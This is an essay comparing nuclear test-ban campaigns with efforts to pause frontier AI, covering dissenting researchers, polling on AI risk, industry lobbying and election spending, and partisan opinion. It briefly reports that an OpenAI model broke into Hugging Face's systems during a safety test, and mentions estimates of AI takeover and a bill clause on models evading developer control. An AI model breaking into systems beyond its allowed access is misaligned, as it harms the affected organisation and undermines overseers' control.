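Some scientists who dissented on nuclear weapons suffered serious consequences. The State Department refused Linus Pauling a passport in 1952. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that he name the people who had helped collect signatures for his petition against nuclear testing, and he refused. J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954 after a hearing that examined both his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his past Communist associations. Edward Teller testified there that he would rather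 see the country's vital interests in other hands.

### AI researchers go public

The best-known AI dissenters have prestige comparable to Pauling's. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks and won a Nobel Prize the next year.

In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). It did not include a call to stop work. Hinton and Bengio also signed the Future of Life Institute's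 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but those company heads did not.

In 2026, warnings came increasingly from people inside the laboratories. Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic when he resigned on September 8. He worked on pretraining, helping to make models more capable. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

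At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He stayed at the company and believed it was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

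David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an Atlantic essay on October 3, he said AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and should work with the rigor of a nuclear plant (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson also told NPR that the company's culture "is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). Someone could accept Robinson's criticisms and still want OpenAI to keep building more powerful models, only more carefully.

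On October 8 Bengio published an essay urging staff who care about safety to leave the frontier AI companies. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported.

A few employees of AI companies have endorsed a halt. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, support the Sanders–Casar bill. Scholz, who said he was not speaking for his employer, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of current development. Two named employees are far fewer than the thousands who signed Pauling's petition, but they were asking Congress to forbid their own employers' most ambitious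 work.

Campaigners have used the insiders' words much as test-ban groups used Pauling's. On the web page for its October walkout, Irreplaceable quoted Coxon, Hubinger and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who wrote that AI "might kill everyone".

### Leaving, staying and owning shares

After Hiroshima, few people doubted what the physicists said about the bomb's power, but Hinton and Christiano are asking people to trust their judgment about AI systems that do not exist yet. Their knowledge of today's models is relevant to that judgment but cannot establish whether it is correct.

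Many physicists returned to universities after the war and no longer depended on the weapons program for a living, though the government funded much of postwar physics. Most employees who warn about AI are still paid by the companies they criticize, often partly in shares. In 2020, Belfield cited a report that AI specialists with little or no experience could already earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock.

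A skeptic can read an insider's warning as promotion, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. This reading is more plausible for a chief executive raising money than for most of the researchers. Coxon left the industry, and Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan would be an odd way to promote it. A fairer objection to Hubinger is that he helps a company build something he thinks might kill everyone. Stanciuc describes the usual defense, that stopping would only give the lead to a less careful competitor.

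The same objection applies to the atomic scientists. Joseph Rotblat seems to have been the only physicist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds before the bomb was finished. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, and later helped found the Pugwash conferences. Franck and Szilard wrote their warnings while still working for the project. By comparison, AI researchers have been more willing to resign.

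AI dissenters also face smaller penalties than the atomic scientists did. No government committee has taken away their passports, and most could find other well-paid work. But OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after Vox reported on it in May 2024. Researchers who give up shares to criticize the company at least show that they aren't speaking out to make money.

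Bengio urged safety researchers to leave. Whether they should depends partly on what they can do from inside. Saachi Jain's safety team at OpenAI found the problems that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, using tests that an outsider could not have run. But companies can cite respected safety staff as evidence that they are being careful, and a departure weakens that evidence.

Resignations could also slow development directly if enough people left. Belfield argues that AI researchers have unusual bargaining power because companies compete for a small supply of skilled people, and he quotes Demis Hassabis's advice to "vote with their feet". But the departure of one pretraining researcher hardly affects Anthropic, and researchers will lose this power if AI takes over more of their work.

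### How divided are the experts?

AI researchers have not reached a consensus in favor of a pause. In a 2023 survey of researchers, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kestin and Soares report a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, which is higher because a minority gave much larger numbers. The typical researcher considered catastrophe unlikely, although 5 percent is a serious risk for an outcome this severe. The survey is also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

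Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the warnings of extinction. He argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world, and that engineers will be able to build safety into the systems that eventually reach it. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company to develop a different kind of model. The rapid progress of language models since then has weakened his first argument. His second argument does not depend on the limits of language models, but he has not shown that the safety methods he expects will work.

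Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the dissenters for other reasons. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this ends in superintelligence. They think AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on its abilities. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. Legislators who find this convincing have a reason to act on AI without pausing it.

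Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about the subject were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about it may make experts worry, but worried experts are also more likely to read about it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan know the arguments well, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their position.

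Climate research suggests that visible disagreement among experts reduces support for campaigns. According to the gateway belief model, people take expert agreement as a cue about what is true, and then become more worried and more willing to support action. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* notes that more than 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are the main cause of warming, but many people underestimate this agreement. Climate campaigners can correct that mistake by reporting the figure, whereas AI campaigners have no such figure.

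Scientific consensus can also increase support for AI. In two preregistered experiments, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* found that telling people about scientific agreement indirectly raised their support for AI research. People who thought experts agreed had more favorable beliefs and more hope. Companies could use the same method to promote AI's medical benefits.

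In Meyer's account, by contrast, nuclear protest movements grew when experts argued in public. An expert dispute can make people pay attention even if it leaves them unsure whom to believe. Attention was enough in the fallout debate because the scientists were arguing about how much harm a measured exposure would do. AI researchers disagree about whether the dangerous system will exist and whether anyone could control it. People who are unsure about those questions may reasonably wait for more evidence before supporting a pause.

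### Competent but not trusted

The public thinks AI scientists know what they are doing but does not much trust them. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked nationally representative samples of American adults to rate different kinds of scientist. These are some of the average ratings out of 5, where higher is better.

| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
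|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

The low score on unintended consequences suggests that many Americans already share part of the dissenters' complaint. But the survey did not distinguish researchers who warn about AI from those who build it, and the public may distrust both. This distrust may hurt Hinton and Bengio less than it hurts company employees. When the Future of Life Institute polled Americans in October 2025 on who should decide how advanced AI develops, their top three choices were international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations, ahead of AI companies.

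### Do researchers' warnings change minds?

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of Americans polled agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and 26 percent disagreed. Of the reasons people gave for disagreeing, 23 percent were that AI would not cause extinction, while others were that different threats were more urgent. These answers do not show whether the famous signatures persuaded anyone. To find that out, researchers have to measure opinions with and without a warning.

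*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, the Zurich experiments. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, with short introductions, while a control group read none. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study, with 3,000 Americans, and by 0.25 in the third, with 4,800, or about 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The experiments tested news coverage, not a named researcher's appeal.

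A longer argument from one person produced a similar change. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading advocate of stopping superintelligence, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes and then took questions for about 48. Kestin and Soares compared 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

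People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, by an average of 12 points. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The study had no control group, the speaker co-wrote it, and people who choose to attend an evening talk on human extinction are not typical. Even before the talk, the audience's average estimate was about three times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

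An appeal to expert opinion did worst of the 11 arguments about AI tested in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll from the research group AI Impacts. Each participant saw one argument and estimated the chance of catastrophe before and after. Across all the arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. A reader of the post suggested a good explanation for the expert argument's result. The argument mentioned that experts put the risk at around 5 percent, but participants had started with an average of 24 percent, so many of them learned that experts were less worried than they were. Hinton's or Christiano's own view might have had the opposite effect.

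Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for advocacy groups, also found that messages about concrete risks to jobs and children worked better than appeals to consensus on the same subjects.

Focus groups held in the summer of 2026 suggest that a real incident can make warnings about AI more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservatives and liberals reacted to arguments about AI risk. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the script described how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most participants had not heard about the break-in, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

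Engagious gives no effect sizes, and other parts of the script changed between the rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the result. The July warnings also came from company heads, whom conservatives may distrust more than they would a researcher who had resigned. Still, the result fits the physicists' experience. Officials set aside the case Franck's group made before anyone had seen the bomb, while Pauling could talk about fallout that was already in children's bones. But someone still has to tell the public why a break-in during a safety test matters, and researchers like Coxon and Robinson, who have worked inside the laboratories and left, are well placed to do it.

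## Is AI capital a stronger opponent than the weapons industry was?

AI companies have more money at stake than the weapons industry had, and a halt would hurt them more, because no government would pay them to stand idle. But they have less authority in Washington than generals and bomb designers did, and they disagree in public about regulation. In November 2026, most of the Republicans in close races who were backed with AI money lost.

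### Who opposed nuclear restraint?

The most effective opponents of a test ban worked for the American government. According to *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation*, the Atomic Energy Commission ran both the tests and the experiments that measured fallout, so an agency with an interest in testing was a main official source on whether it was safe. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman from 1953 to 1958, argued against a ban inside the administration.

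Los Alamos and Livermore, the laboratories that designed the bombs, had the advantage of secrecy. Few outsiders knew enough to dispute Teller and Lawrence when they promised Eisenhower cleaner bombs, and the White House had no full-time science adviser until November 1957.

Weapons contractors relied on jobs for political support. Rockwell, which built the B-1 bomber to carry nuclear weapons, spread the work among suppliers in 48 states, so nearly every senator had constituents who gained from it. The Committee on the Present Danger, founded in 1976 by former officials, academics and business leaders, used alarm about Soviet strength to campaign against SALT II, Carter's 1979 arms treaty. The Senate never approved the treaty, but the committee was not solely responsible, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the treaty's remaining chances.

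### What the Joint Chiefs got for their support

The Senate approved the 1963 test ban 80–19, but a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, so it would have failed if 15 supporters had changed sides. The JFK Library describes the Senate as divided before Kennedy won it over. Many senators looked for guidance to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who had long resisted a ban.

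The chiefs' conditions became known as the safeguards, and Kennedy put them in writing for Senate leaders shortly before the vote. The most important were continued underground testing and strong laboratories.

The promise about laboratories was meant to address the fear that bomb designers would leave if they had nothing to test. Experience gave this fear little support. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty – Understandings*, a record of the treaty debate in the CIA's files, cites testimony that the laboratories stayed highly efficient and hired more staff during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

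About two-thirds of American nuclear tests took place after the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The National Security Archive considers the end of the superpowers' open-air tests a significant public health success, but adds that the treaty helped them develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. Those tests continued for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2013).

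The military gave up the tests that frightened voters and kept the ones it could use to improve its weapons. The safeguards were probably worth accepting for parents who wanted to keep fallout out of milk, since Kennedy might have lost the vote without them, but they were a bad deal for campaigners who wanted to end the arms race. AI companies could seek a similar deal, accepting strict rules on chatbots for children in return for a legal guarantee that they may keep training larger models.

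### Lobbying is cheap for AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

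Lobbying spending has grown faster at the newer AI companies than at the older technology companies. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, puts Google's lobbying at about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft's at about $5 million, roughly what they spent in previous years. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. The companies want to limit regulation and influence rules on data centers and advanced models.

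OpenAI and Anthropic spend a tiny share of their revenue on lobbying. They spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). They took in more than $18 billion in the same months, so about one dollar in every 5,700 went to lobbying, and they could spend ten times as much without investors noticing.

Lobbyists have many AI bills to target. POGO cites a count of at least 99 in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. Some of the industry's election money went to candidates who wanted more regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

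### How AI money fared in the midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates.

Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

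The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a defeat for regulation. Bores said the spending had helped raise AI as an issue (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

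After that, Leading the Future mostly avoided close races. Some of the contests that it or Public First did enter were these:

| Race | Candidate | Supporter | Approximate spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data center group | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
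| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won |

Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won in South Carolina, used the money against her opponent by calling her "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in important races. But Democrats did well across the country, so some of the Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. Public First's candidates also had mixed results, which suggests that a network's position on AI mattered less than which party it backed.

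*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that super PACs for the cryptocurrency and AI industries together were on the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result. Crypto groups supplied about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, so the losses are stronger evidence about crypto's influence than about that of AI companies. The losses still matter for AI because a super PAC's power over Congress comes partly from lawmakers' fear that it can end their careers. White's later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), explains how crypto groups had maintained that fear by backing safe candidates and then advertising their high success rate.

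In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, as reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The super PAC Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Its donors could easily replace the money, but they would need a better way to spend it.

### Who would pay for a pause?

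The government paid weapons contractors and could replace a canceled contract with another. President Carter canceled the B-1 bomber in 1977, but Rockwell was also building the space shuttle, and the Air Force kept paying for research on the bomber until Reagan revived the program in 1981. The weapons laboratories were even safer financially, since they grew during a moratorium on their own tests.

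Frontier AI companies depend on customers and private investors, and they have committed far more money than the US government spends on nuclear weapons. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI, and planned to spend considerably more in 2026. The Congressional Budget Office expects US nuclear forces to cost about $95 billion a year on average over the decade from 2025.

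Investors have supplied this money because they expect enormous growth. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that raises money on such expectations cannot easily tell shareholders that it will stop improving its main product.

However, a short pause need not destroy an AI company's value. Suppose investors expect a return of 10 percent a year and value a company at $1 trillion. If all its competitors paused too and all its future profits arrived a year late, the company would be worth about $909 billion, a loss of 9 percent. In practice it might lose less, because it could keep selling its existing models and save money on training.

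The greater danger for AI companies in a pause is running out of cash. They would still owe interest, rent and salaries, while their chips lost value as better ones appeared. OpenAI, which still spends more than it earns, would have to ask investors to cover its losses without a new model to offer them. Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters by September and could hold out longer. If investors suspected that a temporary pause would become permanent, they might refuse to lend to either company.

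The US government could compensate AI companies for a pause, as Germany compensated energy companies when it closed their nuclear power stations. But few members of Congress would want to defend using taxpayers' money to pay some of the world's richest companies to stop development.

Ordinary savers would share the losses from an AI pause. At the end of 2025, seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, which many American retirement funds track. If those seven fell by 30 percent, a person with $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund would lose about $10,000. The test ban posed no comparable threat to household savings. AI companies can therefore argue that a pause would hurt people's savings, which can appeal even to voters who distrust them.

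### When a chief executive asks to slow down

Unlike weapons contractors, some AI companies have asked Congress to restrain them. In the September essay that several rivals endorsed, Amodei acknowledged that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. More than 1,000 AI workers also petitioned the government for regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

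Campaigners can see this as an opportunity. Meyer considers this kind of elite division important for nuclear protest, and it makes it harder for politicians to dismiss a slowdown as the demand of people who do not understand the technology. Anthropic has also accepted some delay to its own work. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one (*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026)).

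Skeptics think the companies want to write their own rules. Karpf points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, so a general slowdown could help it keep its lead. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues from the right that the companies don't need to capture regulation because they write it. Large companies can often afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor.

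The best evidence for the skeptics is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on October 16. It would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

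The bill relied on outside evaluators, whom the companies could pay as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argues that the draft might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and that passing a weak law could use up Congress's willingness to act.

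Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft turned proposals the company had been making for months into bill text and left out some things the company wanted. He said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new for the company to know whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*) answers that legislators treat a company's draft as its request, so a weak draft lowers the starting point for negotiation. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws, conceding that its wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

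Cimino's explanation is plausible, since companies do ask for what they think Congress will pass. But the draft resembles the 1963 safeguards in that it would protect the companies' main activity. It would let the government act against a model's release or use in extreme cases but leave training alone. The public learned of Anthropic's conditions from a leak, whereas the Joint Chiefs had stated theirs openly.

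Amodei went further in November, proposing that companies be legally required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successor. Anthropic had voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. One would expect such a proposal from a company that accepts delay if its rivals must accept it too. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that people outside Anthropic responded unenthusiastically to his proposals.

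A company can sincerely fear what it is building and still prefer rules that suit its business, so campaigners do not have to settle which motive is stronger. They can quote Amodei's warnings in support of regulation and still oppose the bill his staff drafted. Knopf found that outsiders in the nuclear case lost influence once the details were under negotiation. Pause campaigners face the same risk, since most of them, unlike the companies, have no lobbyists involved at that stage.

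### Have falling share prices weakened the industry?

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent on November 5, two days after the midterms, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

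Local opposition therefore seems to have affected investors as well as town councils. A company unsure of getting permission to build may have to pay lenders more, even if it eventually gets permission. But the effect of the ballot measures is hard to separate from that of other worries about AI profits, and investors could quickly regain confidence if companies found enough towns willing to let them build.

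Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price of $83 in late November. After Amodei announced the training delay and the proposed speed limit, they rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85. The rise suggests that investors can tolerate a small delay, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and they may have been responding to other news. It also does not show how they would react to a year-long halt.

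The industry still has political influence despite lower share prices. Lobbying costs too little for a market decline to affect it much, and worried savers may make politicians more reluctant to impose a pause. A company whose shares are falling can also warn, more believably than during the boom, that new restrictions would eliminate jobs and reduce retirement savings.

A long slump in AI investment might slow frontier training more than any campaign has, because companies would struggle to pay for larger runs. But it would encourage people to believe that AI had been overhyped, which would make warnings about superintelligence less persuasive. Without a law restricting it, training could speed up again as soon as investors returned.

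## Will concern about AI stay cross-partisan?

Concern about AI still crosses party lines, but less evenly than in 2025. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats think AI is developing too fast, though Democrats are now much more likely to think so. In the 2026 midterms, most voters cared more about prices, health care and the war with Iran than about AI.

### The test ban needed Republican votes

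The Senate approved the test ban 80–19 in 1963, with 55 Democrats and 25 Republicans in favor and 11 Democrats and 8 Republicans against. Approval required 66 votes, 11 more than the Democrats provided. Fascinating Politics' *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that both parties had liberal and conservative wings at the time. Nine of the 11 Democratic opponents were Southerners, including Richard Russell, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee.

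Everett Dirksen, the Senate Republican leader, supported the nuclear test ban treaty (Council for a Livable World, *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary*, 2009). After the vote, President Kennedy commended the leaders of both parties (Kennedy, *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote*, 1963). Barry Goldwater, who became the Republican presidential nominee a year later, voted against the treaty.

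By the end of the century, nuclear testing had become a party issue. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings on the treaty to ban tests of every size. The Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, was confident he had the votes to defeat it and called for a quick vote, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate rejected the treaty 48–51 (Voteview's *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325* (1999)). Only four Republicans supported it, whereas three-quarters of Senate Republicans had voted for the 1963 test ban. Party loyalty was not the only reason the 1999 treaty failed, because it also covered underground tests, which the 1963 treaty did not.

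### What the freeze gained and lost as a Democratic cause

The nuclear freeze also began with support in both parties. In June 1982 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution 26–9, with seven Republicans in favor (The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*). That August the full House chose an alternative backed by Reagan, 204 to 202. In December, 50 House Republicans broke with their party to vote against the MX missile, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public*.

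Democrats gained 26 House seats in the 1982 midterms, and on May 4, 1983, the House passed a nuclear freeze resolution 278–149. Of the members who voted, 218 of 261 Democrats (84 percent) supported it, compared with 60 of 166 Republicans (36 percent). According to Illinois Issues (1983), the only member of the Illinois delegation to cross party lines was a Chicago Democrat who voted no.

The freeze won 76 more votes than it had in August, more than the new Democratic seats can account for. A weaker text also helped. Reagan's supporters had added a provision that would end any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). The resolution also tied the freeze to "maintaining equal overall nuclear capabilities" (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, 1983). After more than 40 hours of debate, both sides claimed victory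 (Time, *A freeze vote that wasn't*). Reagan called the final version "greatly improved" but still would not support it (Reagan Library, 1983).

In 1984 the freeze entered the Democratic platform. The campaign's ties to the party had already brought it committee chairmen willing to schedule hearings and leaders willing to spend weeks of floor time on its resolution, and now it also had the support of a presidential nominee. But Republicans who spoke up for the freeze that year were helping Walter Mondale, who carried only Minnesota and the District of Columbia. The economy was recovering strongly and Mondale had promised to raise taxes, so the result was weak evidence of how voters felt about nuclear weapons, but it still left the freeze identified with the losing side. This mattered because the campaign's firmest achievement in Congress, the limit on the MX missile, had depended partly on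 Republicans who defied their own president.

### How far apart are the parties on AI?

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Tech Brew, 2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed. The share of Democrats who felt this way had risen from 46 percent in 2023 to 51 percent (Mahoning Matters), while the share of Republicans had fallen to 50 percent (Pew Research Center, 2025).

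In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found a wide gap in the other direction. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76 percent of Democrats thought so, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since the margins of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans put the true difference between about 16 and 28 points (AP-NORC 2026).

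Pew and AP-NORC asked about different things. Pew asked whether the "increased use" of AI in daily life makes people feel excited or concerned, which could bring to mind a chatbot or a child's homework. AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development, which is closer to a judgment on companies and government policy. Someone could dislike AI in daily life and still want the country to develop it quickly, perhaps because of China.

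Pew asked two other questions in both 2024 and 2026, and those answers make a fairer comparison (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). The table includes people who lean toward each party.

| View | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
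| Same question | February 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| Same question | February 2026 | 53% | 65% |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 54% | 76% |

The trend is therefore real, but its size is uncertain because the questions differed. Democrats had more trust in government regulation in 2024, and Republicans had more in 2026. Much of that shift probably reflects the change of president, since people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. The change of president explains less about trust in companies, where the gap between the parties grew from one point to 12. Democrats may have come to associate the AI industry with the Trump administration.

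Republicans and Democrats still agree on some of what matters most to pause campaigners. Labow reports that similar shares of each party want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. Republicans care more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats care more about the environment (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). A campaign that focuses on data centers' water use is likely to recruit more Democrats than one that focuses on human control.

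### Neither party owns the issue

Neither party has a clear lead on AI in the polls. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. In an NBC News poll six months earlier, 20 percent said the Republicans were better on AI and 19 percent said the Democrats were, according to The Washington Times (2026). When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would do better, 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

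By mid-October the Democrats may have gained a small lead in trust on AI. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) poll, 26 percent of adults trusted the Democrats on the issue, 19 percent trusted the Republicans, and 49 percent trusted neither party. That was the highest "neither" figure among the poll's 13 issues. The next highest was 41 percent, for corruption in government. On health care, where Democrats led by 23 points, it was 30 percent.

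This distrust gives campaigners an opening with both parties, because politicians who take up AI do not have to oppose an established party position. It also gives each party a reason to try to claim the issue, and if one succeeds, that might drive the other away from it.

### Alliances between left and right

The most ambitious proposals come from the left. Bernie Sanders is an independent who sits with the Senate Democrats, and Greg Casar, the co-sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, is a Texas Democrat who has led the House's progressive caucus. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, warned in November 2025 that AI would "destroy us" unless regulating it became a national priority.

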